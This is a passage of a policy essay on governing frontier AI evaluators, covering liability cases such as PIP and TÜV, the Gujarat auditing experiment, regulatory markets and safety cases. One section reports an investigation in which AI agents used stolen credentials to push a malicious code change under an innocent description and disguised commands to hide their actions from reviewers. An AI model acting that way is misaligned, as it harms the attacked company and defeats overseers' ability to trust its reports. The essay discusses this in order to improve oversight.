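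| Compliance judgement | Developer before release, Commission afterwards | Internet regulator before launch |
| Where most discretion lies | How much risk is acceptable | Which answers are acceptable, and whether to register the service |

The Chinese regulator publishes the names of registered services but not its reasons for accepting or refusing them. Users can complain about a service to the company or to officials. Chinese law also lets people sue over an official decision that affects their legal interests, but a member of the public who merely thought a chatbot unsafe would have trouble meeting that condition. They also could not show that the test was too easy without the questions and the graded answers.

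Under EU law, companies that build on someone else's model can lodge a complaint about its developer, and insiders can report anonymously, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). If a company's complaint leads to formal proceedings, the Commission must hear that company's views before closing them. The Commission's complaints tool for the general public does not cover the duties of general-purpose model developers.

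Going to court is harder still, because a person can normally challenge an EU decision addressed to someone else only if it affects them directly and individually. Campaign groups rarely pass this test. A researcher who thought a limit of three times was too lax could write to the AI Office or to a member of the scientific panel, but neither would have to act.

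## Who answers for a wrong compliance judgement?

When a dangerous model wrongly passes an assessment, the people it later harms may never have heard of the assessment. Usually their only legal remedy is money, and they can get it only if the law makes someone liable.

### Two mistakes with different losers

If an evaluator fails a safe model, the developer loses sales and its customers lose the model's benefits. The developer learns of the decision at once and has the documents and lawyers to contest it. Passing a dangerous model mostly harms third parties, who often discover the mistake only afterwards.

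| Remedy | A safe model failed | A dangerous model passed |
|---|---|---|
| Re-testing | Can correct the mistake within weeks | Works only if someone suspects the mistake in time |
| Appeal | Suits a developer, which has a motive and the evidence | Often nobody has both the right and a reason to appeal |
| Loss of licence | Removes a bad evaluator but does not clear the model | Protects the public from the evaluator's next mistake |
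| Penalty | Discourages careless or biased failures | Discourages careless passes, but the money goes to the state |
| Damages | Could cover lost sales, which are hard to prove | Pay the victims, if someone at fault can afford it |

A law that punishes only wrong passes, or only wrong failures, encourages the other mistake. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would revoke licences for wrong passes but has no similar rule for wrong failures.

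### Eight visits by appointment

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, sold silicone breast implants around the world. EU law required a notified body to assess them, and PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company. TÜV had to examine the implants' design file and audit PIP's quality system, meaning its procedures for making and checking implants. PIP told TÜV that it used an approved medical silicone, but it filled many implants with industrial silicone. The French authorities discovered this in 2010.

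Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed in 2012. PIP was insolvent by then, so she sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have revealed the fraud. According to the German courts' findings, TÜV visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, announced every visit in advance, and never inspected business records or had an implant examined. An appeal court held that these checks were enough when nobody suspected anything. It also held that the purpose of TÜV's work was not to protect patients, and that letting patients rely on its contract with PIP would extend TÜV's liability indefinitely.

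Germany's highest civil court asked the EU's Court of Justice what the law required of TÜV. In *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), known as *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*, the Court held that a notified body's work is meant to protect patients. A notified body had no general duty to visit unannounced, examine devices or read business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to do everything necessary to find out whether the certificate should stand. The Court reasoned that the body's duties would mean nothing if it could ignore such evidence.

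The Court of Justice left compensation to national law. EU law required notified bodies to carry liability insurance, but that requirement alone did not give patients a right to sue them. In June 2017 the German court dismissed Schmitt's claim because the lower courts had found no warning signs that TÜV should have acted on.

### The gel that PIP did not buy

French judges did find warning signs. A commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013, but an appeal court reversed that ruling in 2015. France's highest civil court annulled the reversal in October 2018, according to a ministerial answer published by the Assemblée nationale, because the appeal judges had not asked whether PIP's accounts would have shown TÜV that the company was buying too little approved gel.

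In February 2021 the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) became the first appeal court to hold TÜV liable. It admitted 13,456 claimants and rejected 6,205. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reported an award of €3,000 to each successful claimant, or about €40 million in total. In May 2021 the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) also ruled against TÜV, in the case that had begun in Toulon.

The highest court, the Cour de cassation (2023), then found that the auditors had seen signs that justified a surprise visit. The orders they checked for approved gel were too small for the number of implants PIP made, and in 2004 PIP bought none. They had also recorded serious and repeated faults in sterilisation and in the handling of complaints. Instead of making a surprise visit, auditors from TÜV's French sister company played down the faults, recommended keeping the certificate and grew steadily closer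 to PIP.

The same court cancelled parts of the appeal rulings, partly because the dates the judges set for TÜV's responsibility did not fit their own findings. The Paris judges had held that TÜV needed to make surprise visits only from September 2006, although they had found the gel purchases suspicious before then. In another judgment that day, the Cour de cassation (2023) dealt with a ruling that went too far back. The appeal judges had blamed TÜV for implants sold from April 2001, although they found that the fraud began in late 2002 and that auditors should have noticed it in November 2004.

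Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses* reported that the court had definitively confirmed TÜV's liability. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) emphasised that the dispute would return to an appeal court in Lyon, and that criminal courts had recognised TÜV as a victim of PIP's fraud. These accounts are compatible, because a certifier can be careless even when a manufacturer has deceived it.

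The litigation continues. In January 2026 the Toulon court ordered the first final compensation, for 371 women. Most of them are British, and some had waited more than 15 years. Their lawyer, quoted by the news agency EFE, put the sums at €6,000 to €47,000 per woman and expected more rulings over the next two years.

The rule in *Schmitt* requires an evaluator to investigate once it has seen a warning sign. This creates an unwelcome incentive to request few documents, since an evaluator that sees fewer documents is less likely to find a warning sign. The French ruling reduced this incentive by holding auditors responsible for noticing what was in papers they had already checked. EU law has since gone further by requiring notified bodies to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years. An AI law could similarly list records that an evaluator must always request, such as those of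 the developer's failed tests.

### Auditors whom the factory could not choose

PIP chose and paid its certifier, but we can't tell from one scandal how much that mattered. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on the same arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute had been required to hire auditors, who visited three times a year and reported emissions to the state regulator.

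The rules already included safeguards. An auditor could not check the same plant for more than three years in a row, needed recertification every two years and could lose its certificate for a false report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while doing one properly at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Some auditors evidently skipped measurements and made up the figures.

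The researchers worked with the regulator and studied all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly selected about half for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings without warning. These "back-checks" usually took place within a couple of weeks of the audit.
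- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The engineers also checked a sample of plants under the old system, where 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false figures were just below the limit. The new system cut the rate of false reports by 23 percentage points, or 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from attracting more honest firms.

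About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower, roughly a fifth of the typical spread in readings. The reductions were largest at the dirtiest plants, which could expect the harshest penalties.

This is strong evidence that auditors respond to who hires them and who checks their work. It also suggests that California's ban on fees that depend on the result will not be enough, since an evaluator can still hope for repeat business. But Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so their experiment could not separate the effects, although other evidence suggested that paying for accuracy helped. Random assignment alone might have achieved little if nobody had repeated the readings. The researchers also warned that the results may not apply to other industries.

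Auditing AI differs from auditing plants in Gujarat in three important ways. Forty-two audit firms took part in the first year of the Gujarat experiment, whereas only a handful of organisations can test whether a frontier model can help with biological weapons. If there are three and one has advised the developer, only two remain for random assignment. A plant in Gujarat that failed to submit an audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity, while many AI evaluators still need a developer's invitation. An engineer can remeasure a chimney's smoke with the same instrument, but two honest AI evaluators may get different answers because they used different harnesses.

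A government could still copy much of the system. It could charge developers a levy, assign evaluators itself and pay a second team to repeat some of the tests. The second team would need the same model version and settings, and the developer should not know which tests that team would repeat. This would catch careless or invented results, but it would not reveal whether the original test measured the right thing, because the second team would repeat any error in the test's design.

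### The $400,000 of credits

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how much an outside evaluator can depend on the company it examines. METR took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's models, according to its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They needed AI to read the roughly 1,300 records of what individual agents had done and thought, because many were millions of words long.

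The credits were not income, since METR could not use them to pay salaries, but METR could not have done the work in the time available without AI, and OpenAI controlled both the supply and the speed. California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a news item on a senator's website, mentions the cost alongside SB 813. The connection is reasonable, because an official licence will not make evaluators independent if they cannot afford such sums themselves.

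OpenAI also influenced the investigation in other ways, most of which METR disclosed:

| Matter | What METR disclosed |
|---|---|
| Scope | OpenAI set the dates. The agreement excluded whether its safeguards worked and whether its planned fixes were adequate |
| Access | METR could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated |
| Publication | OpenAI could remove non-public information and limited direct quotes from the agents' reasoning to thirty |
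| Relationship | METR relies on good relations with developers and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators. This affected its judgement during drafting and editing |
| Tools | METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack |

One agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with an innocent-sounding description. Sol's summary of the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second Sol agent then suggested that the first might have overstated the problem. METR found no specific case of Sol lying but was not confident that it would have noticed one.

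These disclosures make the report more credible, and so does OpenAI's response when METR objected to gaps in the data. The first set of about 285 records came from a search for signs of the intrusion. After METR's second draft noted that the data was incomplete, OpenAI provided 1,196 records of agents that had used the main message board. METR also said that OpenAI's removals hid nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

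But OpenAI could have refused, and METR had no power to make it comply. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the NTSB, the US air-crash investigator. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has also asked for more access, so that outside experts can run the models involved and analyse their training data.

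The investigation was fact-finding, so METR did not have to decide whether OpenAI had broken a rule. The same terms would be much harder to defend for a compliance judgement, because a company that sets the scope could leave out the part it expects to fail.

### Should a pass protect the developer?

Some proposals would encourage developers to accept outside review by protecting them from lawsuits. In 2025 Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, suggested that government-approved private bodies certify developers that volunteer, and that certified developers get protection from liability when customers misuse their models. An early version of SB 813 would also have helped certified developers defend against claims for injury and property damage, but the final law only makes the fact that an audit took place relevant evidence.

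Supporters argue that few developers will volunteer for assessment unless they gain something from it. They also think courts are poorly suited to setting technical standards, since juries decide years after the event and may disagree with each other. Critics object that protecting developers from lawsuits shifts the loss to people who had no say in who assessed the model. If criminals use a certified model to shut down a hospital and the hospital cannot sue the developer, the hospital and its patients bear the loss.

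Protection also changes what a developer spends on safety. Suppose a $2 million safeguard would reduce the chance of a $500 million disaster by one percentage point, which is worth $5 million on average. A developer that expected to pay for the disaster would buy the safeguard, but a fully protected developer would save money by leaving it out unless the evaluator required it. The evaluator would then have to think of every worthwhile precaution, even though the developer knows the model better.

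American law already gives some approved products this kind of protection. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst in a patient's artery during surgery. The Supreme Court held that the patient could not sue under state law over the design or label, because the Food and Drug Administration had approved the device and the statute barred states from adding different requirements. The Court noted that the agency spent an average of 1,200 hours reviewing each such application. A certificate from a private evaluator chosen by the developer is a weaker reason to bar lawsuits than that kind of review.

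As an intermediate option, a law could presume that a certified developer was careful unless the victim proves otherwise. It could limit the presumption to risks the evaluator tested, and cancel it if the developer withheld information. This would reward developers for participating while still letting victims sue over a bad assessment. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend a different kind of protection, for good-faith auditing and safety research, that avoids a "liability gap". This would protect auditors and researchers without excusing developers for the problems they cause.

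### Should evaluators pay for their mistakes?

Lawyers have worried about unlimited claims against private checkers for almost a century. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants had approved the books of an insolvent rubber importer, and a lender lost money by relying on their certificate. New York's highest court held that the lender could not sue the accountants for mere carelessness, partly because a single slip could expose them to claims of unknown size from unknown people. The German appeal court used a similar argument against Schmitt. The argument is less persuasive for patients, who cannot inspect the silicone, than for lenders, who can make their own enquiries or charge more interest.

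The size of the possible loss makes it hard to hold AI evaluators fully liable. Suppose an evaluator charges $2 million, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its carelessness leads to a $10 billion disaster. The expected cost of full liability is $10 million, five times the fee. An insurer would have to charge at least that much, if it offered cover at all. Small non-profits would leave the field, and the remaining evaluators might fail any model they had doubts about or write reports too hedged to be useful.

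Immunity would avoid those costs, and public supervisors sometimes have it. In *Paul* (2004), the Court of Justice accepted that German law could prevent depositors from suing the banking supervisor over a failed bank. But a private evaluator competes for customers, and without liability it has little to lose by being too lenient unless someone can take away its licence. Brundage and colleagues propose a supervisory body for AI auditors, modelled on the PCAOB, that could revoke their accreditation.

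Making evaluators liable for carelessness up to a fixed limit, with compulsory insurance, seems better than either extreme. A limit of $20 million would reduce the expected cost in the example to $20,000. The possibility of owing $20 million would still frighten a small organisation, and an insurer would want to see how the organisation worked before covering it. Liability far above an evaluator's assets and insurance cover adds little deterrence, because a bankrupt evaluator cannot pay the excess.

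The limit would cover only 0.2 percent of the victims' losses, so the developer must remain liable for the rest. After the 737 MAX crashes, families could sue Boeing, which was able to pay, whereas PIP's victims turned to TÜV largely because PIP could not pay them. A law could also require AI developers to carry insurance, though no ordinary policy would cover a catastrophe that killed thousands of people.

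### A record that someone else can check

These remedies work only if someone can tell why the evaluator reached its conclusion. The directive in *Schmitt* required a notified body to include its inspection findings and "a reasoned assessment" in its decision, but the decision went to the manufacturer, not to patients. Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to cover scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations, and to state the assumptions the findings depend on. For a frontier model, a reviewer would need at least the following.

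| What the evaluator records | What a reviewer can then check |
|---|---|
| The exact criterion, and how the evaluator read any unclear words | Whether it applied the right rule |
| Model version, harness, settings and number of attempts | Whether another team can repeat the test |
| Every result, including excluded ones and the reasons for excluding them | Whether the exclusions changed the answer, as they did in Flint |
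| Warning signs, and what the evaluator did about them | Whether it was careless |
| How it treated doubt, and why the results led to a pass or fail | Whether the conclusion was reasonable |
| Refused access, removed passages, payments and free computing | How much the developer could have influenced the result |
| Changes to the model that would make the judgement out of date | Whether it still applies |

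The full record may contain trade secrets or instructions for an attack, so the public may get only a summary. The regulator and any court reviewing the decision should see everything, and someone independent of the developer should confirm that the summary is fair.

Evaluators also have to protect the record from the model. METR estimated that in more than 7 percent of the records it examined, agents had deliberately disguised actions by making one command look like another. The cases it found were small experiments and easy to spot, but METR could not rule out better-hidden ones. An evaluator should therefore keep its own log on a system that the model cannot reach. It should keep that log for a long time, because courts may review its work many years later. In 2023, French judges were still deciding what TÜV's auditors should have noticed during three days in November 2004.

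## Should evaluators also write the detailed criteria?

The auditors in Gujarat compared their readings with legal limits they had no part in setting. For an AI evaluator, the law may contain only a word such as "substantial", which someone still has to turn into a limit. Some proposals would give evaluators that job because they know most about what a test can show. Others would give it to someone else because developers often choose their evaluators and may prefer a lenient one.

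### Four proposals

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Hadfield and Clark proposed that governments license private regulators, either companies or non-profits, to write detailed rules for AI and enforce them. The government would set only the required outcome, either as a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or as a principle, such as a "reasonably low" accident rate. Every company in the field would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one and switch later. A private regulator of self-driving cars might demand driving data, use software to spot risky behaviour and collect fines. The government would check the results and could suspend or revoke the regulator's licence. Gillian Hadfield was an adviser to OpenAI at the time and Jack Clark is a founder of Anthropic, so both had ties to companies that such regulators would oversee.

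In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) built on this idea but made participation voluntary. Licensed private bodies would publish their own safety standards and audit participating developers once a year. In return, victims of a customer's misuse could not sue a certified developer for damages unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The developer would remain liable if a model it was using internally escaped and harmed someone. A government commission would license and investigate the private bodies but would have no broad power to write rules.

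Brundage and colleagues would have private auditors examine a developer's whole organisation, including its security and the models it uses internally. They also propose a supervisory body, their version of the PCAOB, whose standards would need final government approval. Auditors would apply criteria fixed in advance. These would be drawn from regulations, international standards, industry practice and the developer's own commitments, with experts filling the gaps. Ball is one of the paper's many co-authors, though they don't all endorse every claim in it.

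The fourth approach, the safety case, gives the evaluator less power. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer chooses the tests and precautions, and a regulator decides whether the argument is convincing. The regulator assumes the system is unsafe until convinced otherwise. Safety cases spread after industrial accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, when critics complained that fixed design rules did not make companies think about all the ways their systems could fail. Regulators now require them for some nuclear plants, oil and gas installations and railways. Most practitioners consider them effective, but there is little hard evidence that they work, and some critics think they give false assurance.

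### What evaluators know

A legislature might ban models that make novices more than 1.5 times as likely to succeed at a dangerous laboratory task, without knowing how many volunteers it would take to measure that increase. An evaluator who had run such a trial would know that few novices finish the task, and might set the limit for an earlier stage that more of them reach. Evaluators are also likely to be the first to notice when a test has stopped working, as ExploitBench did, and could replace it quickly.

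Hadfield and Clark think that regulation also needs new technology, such as software that monitors AI systems automatically, and that few people will invest in developing it unless they can sell it. Ball doubts that governments would pay for enough expertise. He notes that Congress left the agency that enforces US export controls on AI chips short of money and with outdated computers, even though the controls had support from both parties.

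These are good reasons to let evaluators choose and revise test methods, but weaker reasons to let them set the limit, as with error rates in benefits software. Expertise can even lead evaluators to base a criterion on whatever is easiest to measure. For example, they might test whether novices can keep cells alive, but novices who can do that may still be a long way from making a virus.

An evaluator that can revise its criteria quickly can also revise them after seeing a client's score. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to choose their own measures and thresholds for success but, like Bogen, recommend fixing these before the results are known. Even then, the evaluator alone would choose the initial threshold.

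### Who chooses the acceptable risk

Hadfield and Clark themselves make part of the case for separating the two roles. They criticise governments for leaving AI rules to private standards bodies, whose technical committees are mostly employees of the companies that will use the standards. To read 14 AI standards, they had to pay about $2,500 and agree not to share them. Like the critics of the EU's AI standards, they would let engineers set standards for preventing steam boiler explosions, but not for preventing discrimination.

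Their solution is for the government to set the outcome, and how well this works depends on how the outcome is worded. If the government sets a maximum crash rate, the private regulator only has to find a way to meet it. If the government asks for a "reasonably low" rate, the private regulator also decides how many crashes are acceptable, which is the most political part of the job.

Ball would leave more to the private bodies by letting them decide what the "heightened standard of care" requires. He prefers them to the juries who would otherwise decide in lawsuits, and a private body would probably produce clearer rules sooner. But unlike jurors, private bodies depend on the developer for future work.

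Both proposals also treat differences between private regulators as useful, because companies and governments can compare methods. Hadfield and Clark imagine seven regulators of facial recognition, with each country licensing the ones it trusts. Three check whether the training data represents the population, three run statistical tests on the finished system, and one asks panels of people to judge individual cases.

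Variety is more dangerous when evaluators set different limits and the risk is misuse. Suppose four evaluators allow a model to multiply novices' success rate by up to 1.5, and a fifth allows up to three. An attacker can use a model that the fifth evaluator approved, so the other four evaluators' stricter limits don't protect anyone from that attacker.

### How lenient evaluators win clients

Three hypothetical licensed evaluators have two clients each. They all apply the 1.5 limit, and their certificates have the same legal value. In a trial of one client's new model, 54 of 200 novices with the model succeed at the task, compared with 40 of 200 without it. The model makes success 1.35 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.94 to 1.93.

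The first evaluator requires the whole interval to be below 1.5, so it refuses to issue a certificate. Its client would need months to run a larger trial, so the client moves to the second evaluator, which goes by the best estimate. The first evaluator has lost half its clients. It can keep its rule and shrink, or decide that going by the best estimate is reasonable.

If the first evaluator changes its rule, the second loses its advantage and may look for another, such as having its testers spend less time trying to get the model to show what it can do. The third has to follow or lose business. An honest expert could defend each of these changes, so standards can fall without anyone lying or taking a bribe. After a few years the most lenient reading of the criteria is normal practice, so an official who compares the three evaluators finds nothing unusual.

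In most markets, customers who get a bad product go elsewhere, but a company choosing its own evaluator wants leniency, and the people endangered by that leniency are not the evaluator's customers. The agencies that rated mortgage investments before the 2008 financial crisis had a similar problem, because the banks selling the investments chose and paid them. Hadfield and Clark point out that these agencies were also shielded from liability and had no formal government oversight.

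The two authors argue that their private regulators would compete on cost, not strictness, because each would have to achieve the outcome the government sets to keep its licence. Their argument is persuasive for cars. If the government tolerates one crash per million miles, a regulator whose clients drive 100 million miles should see about 100 crashes. A lax regulator whose clients crash twice as often would see about 200, far too many to blame on chance.

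Catastrophes are too rare for the government to judge regulators by their results, which would also make it hard to tell when an IVO should lose its licence. The government would have to judge the regulators' methods instead, which requires the expertise it had hoped they would supply.

### Safeguards and their weak points

Ball proposes that if the commission revokes a private body's licence for negligence, every developer that body certified should lose its protection from lawsuits. A careful developer would then avoid a lax evaluator, because it could lose its own protection if another client caused a disaster. Ball calls this a blunt instrument and intends it only for serious misconduct.

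The penalty could also backfire. If one evaluator certified four of the five leading developers, revoking its licence would expose all four to lawsuits at once, so the commission might not dare to revoke it. A developer that wanted secure protection from lawsuits would then have a reason to join the largest evaluator, no matter how lax it was.

Hadfield and Clark suggest limiting each regulator's market share. Under a 40 percent limit, five developers would need at least three regulators, each with staff who can test for biological risks. Hadfield and Clark concede that competition is hard to sustain when only two or three companies develop a type of AI. They also expect their system to make oversight easier, because a government could watch five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies. That advantage disappears for frontier models, which only a handful of companies build.

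Hadfield and Clark hope that rival regulators will report each other for cheating. Rivals might expose invented data, but they have less to report when a regulator is lenient by interpreting an interval in a defensible way. They also may never see the confidential results.

Another safeguard is to reduce an auditor's dependence on any one client. Brundage and colleagues note that other professions treat it as a warning sign when one client provides 10 or 15 percent of a firm's fees. An AI auditor with five clients paying equal fees would get 20 percent from each, so the threshold might have to be higher, or auditors would need other work. They also recommend standard contract terms, waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and a ban on lead auditors owning shares in the company they audit. They call for progress by the end of 2026 on payment methods that make auditors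 less dependent on their clients, and the Gujarat experiment supports that advice.

However, even a fully independent auditor has to decide how to treat an interval from 0.94 to 1.93. Brundage and colleagues want their proposed supervisory body to set auditing standards, as the PCAOB does, but they expect companies, auditors, regulators and standards bodies to develop the criteria together. This leaves unclear who would settle a disagreement about the limit.

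If a body with no clients had written a single rule on doubtful results that applied to every evaluator, the first evaluator in the example would have had no reason to give way. Evaluators would still compete on whatever the rule left open, such as how hard their testers try, so someone would also have to inspect their work.

### Officials need checking too

A government body that sets the limit has no clients, but it still faces pressure. Ball draws on public choice economics, which studies officials as people with their own incentives. Developers may persuade a regulator to write rules that suit them, especially if it relies on them for information. Other groups, such as lawyers, doctors and teachers, could lobby a central AI regulator to protect their jobs, for example by requiring a licensed professional to check a model's work. Ball thinks elected legislators should settle such conflicts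 openly, so he would keep his commission's powers narrow.

Hadfield and Clark worry that politicians will start dictating technical details after a well-publicised accident. A limit chosen in a panic could be too strict to be useful, or could address that accident without preventing the next one.

Giving officials a safety case to judge doesn't remove these problems. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the regulator's judgement is partly subjective, which leaves room for favours, and that a regulator that never has to write detailed rules may not develop much expertise of its own. But lobbyists may find it easier to influence one set of rules than a series of reviews. The paper suggests that regulators publish guidance on how they review safety cases, explain individual decisions or let someone audit them.

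Officials who set a limit of 1.5 should meet at least the standard expected of a private evaluator. They should publish a draft with the evidence for it, answer objections, disclose their meetings with developers and review the limit by a fixed date. The way they apply the limit to individual companies needs even closer attention. In Flint, the limit was public, but officials used their less visible power over samples to bring the city under it.

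### Who should design the test

A government that sets the limit still has to decide who should design the test for it. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, offer criteria for this choice. Some concern the risk:

- how rare the necessary expertise is
- whether the work requires classified information
- how urgently someone needs the test
- how strong an incentive the designer has to prevent the harm

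Others concern the method:

- how much access to the model the designer needs
- what the work costs
- which technical skills it takes
- how easily an outsider can verify that the test works

The paper first uses these criteria to rule out anyone who lacks the skills, access or money. It then considers which of the rest would be quickest and which are independent enough. A developer with a conflict of interest could still design the test if a public body would notice that the test didn't work.

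The answer can differ from one test to another, even within biology. For a test of whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced weapons, Thurnherr and colleagues favour a government institute, because the work may involve secrets and deep access to the model. For a trial of whether a model helps people use public knowledge, they would fund several outside groups, and perhaps also require developers to produce tests that others can verify. They assume that such a trial is fairly cheap to develop, though the eight-week biology trial showed that it is not cheap to run.

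The paper also notes that designing a test can include writing the criteria for assessing its results. A government that asks a developer to design the test should therefore say explicitly that the developer does not also choose the pass mark.

### One limit under three designs

Under the invented limit, a model may not make novices more than 1.5 times as likely to succeed at the dangerous task. The table shows how this limit would work under three of the proposals.

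| Decision | Regulatory market | Supervised auditing | Safety case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | Government, or the private regulator if the government sets only a principle | Law or a standard if there is one, otherwise the developer's commitment or outside experts | Usually the public regulator, though the developer may propose it |
| Test | Private regulator | Auditor | Developer |
| Treatment of doubt | Private regulator, unless its licence settles the matter | Auditor, within the supervisory body's standards | Developer must resolve it to the public regulator's satisfaction |
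| Verdict | Private regulator | Auditor | Public regulator |
| Appeal | Not specified, but the developer can switch regulators | Arbitration or a similar procedure | Normally a court |

In the regulatory market, whether the developer with a result of 1.35 passes depends on which regulator it hired. If it fails, switching regulators may be quicker than appealing. An American law on this model would probably still need to provide a real appeal to a public agency, given the court rulings on horse racing and on FINRA's attempt to expel a brokerage.

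Under supervised auditing, the limit might come from the developer's own framework. If the developer promised there to stay below 1.5 but didn't mention intervals, the auditor has to interpret the promise before judging whether the developer kept it. The auditor could report that the model probably complies and include the auditor's level of confidence, which is more informative than a bare pass. If the developer disputes the conclusion, an arbitrator might settle the matter, but arbitration is usually private, so the next auditor might never learn how the arbitrator interpreted the limit.

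With a safety case, the developer has to account for the top of the interval, 1.93. If success rates stayed the same, it would need about 2,300 novices in each group to bring that figure below 1.5. A more practical approach would be to argue that the model's safeguards stop novices from getting the help at all. Buhl and colleagues call this a control argument. An inability argument, by contrast, claims that the model isn't capable enough to cause serious harm. They expect inability arguments to fail as models improve, and warn that methods for supporting the alternatives are not yet well established. The regulator would therefore need staff who could find flaws in an unfamiliar argument. If it refused the model, a court would probably defer to its technical judgement.

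A regulator could also replace the 1.5 limit with a direct limit on harm. In an example from Buhl and colleagues, a risk is unacceptable if the model has at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. The model that passed one evaluator's comparison of benefits and risks under the FRONTIER Act had a 0.1 percent yearly chance of contributing to 10,000 deaths, which is 10,000 times the chance this limit allows. No laboratory trial could measure a chance as small as the limit, so the developer would have to estimate how many people might attempt an attack and how many would succeed. Most of the dispute would be about those estimates.

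Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators use safety cases for the most advanced models and gradually replace them with precise rules for later models of similar capability. A limit of 1.5 could then begin as part of one developer's safety case, and the regulator could make it binding on all developers once several trials had shown that it could be measured.
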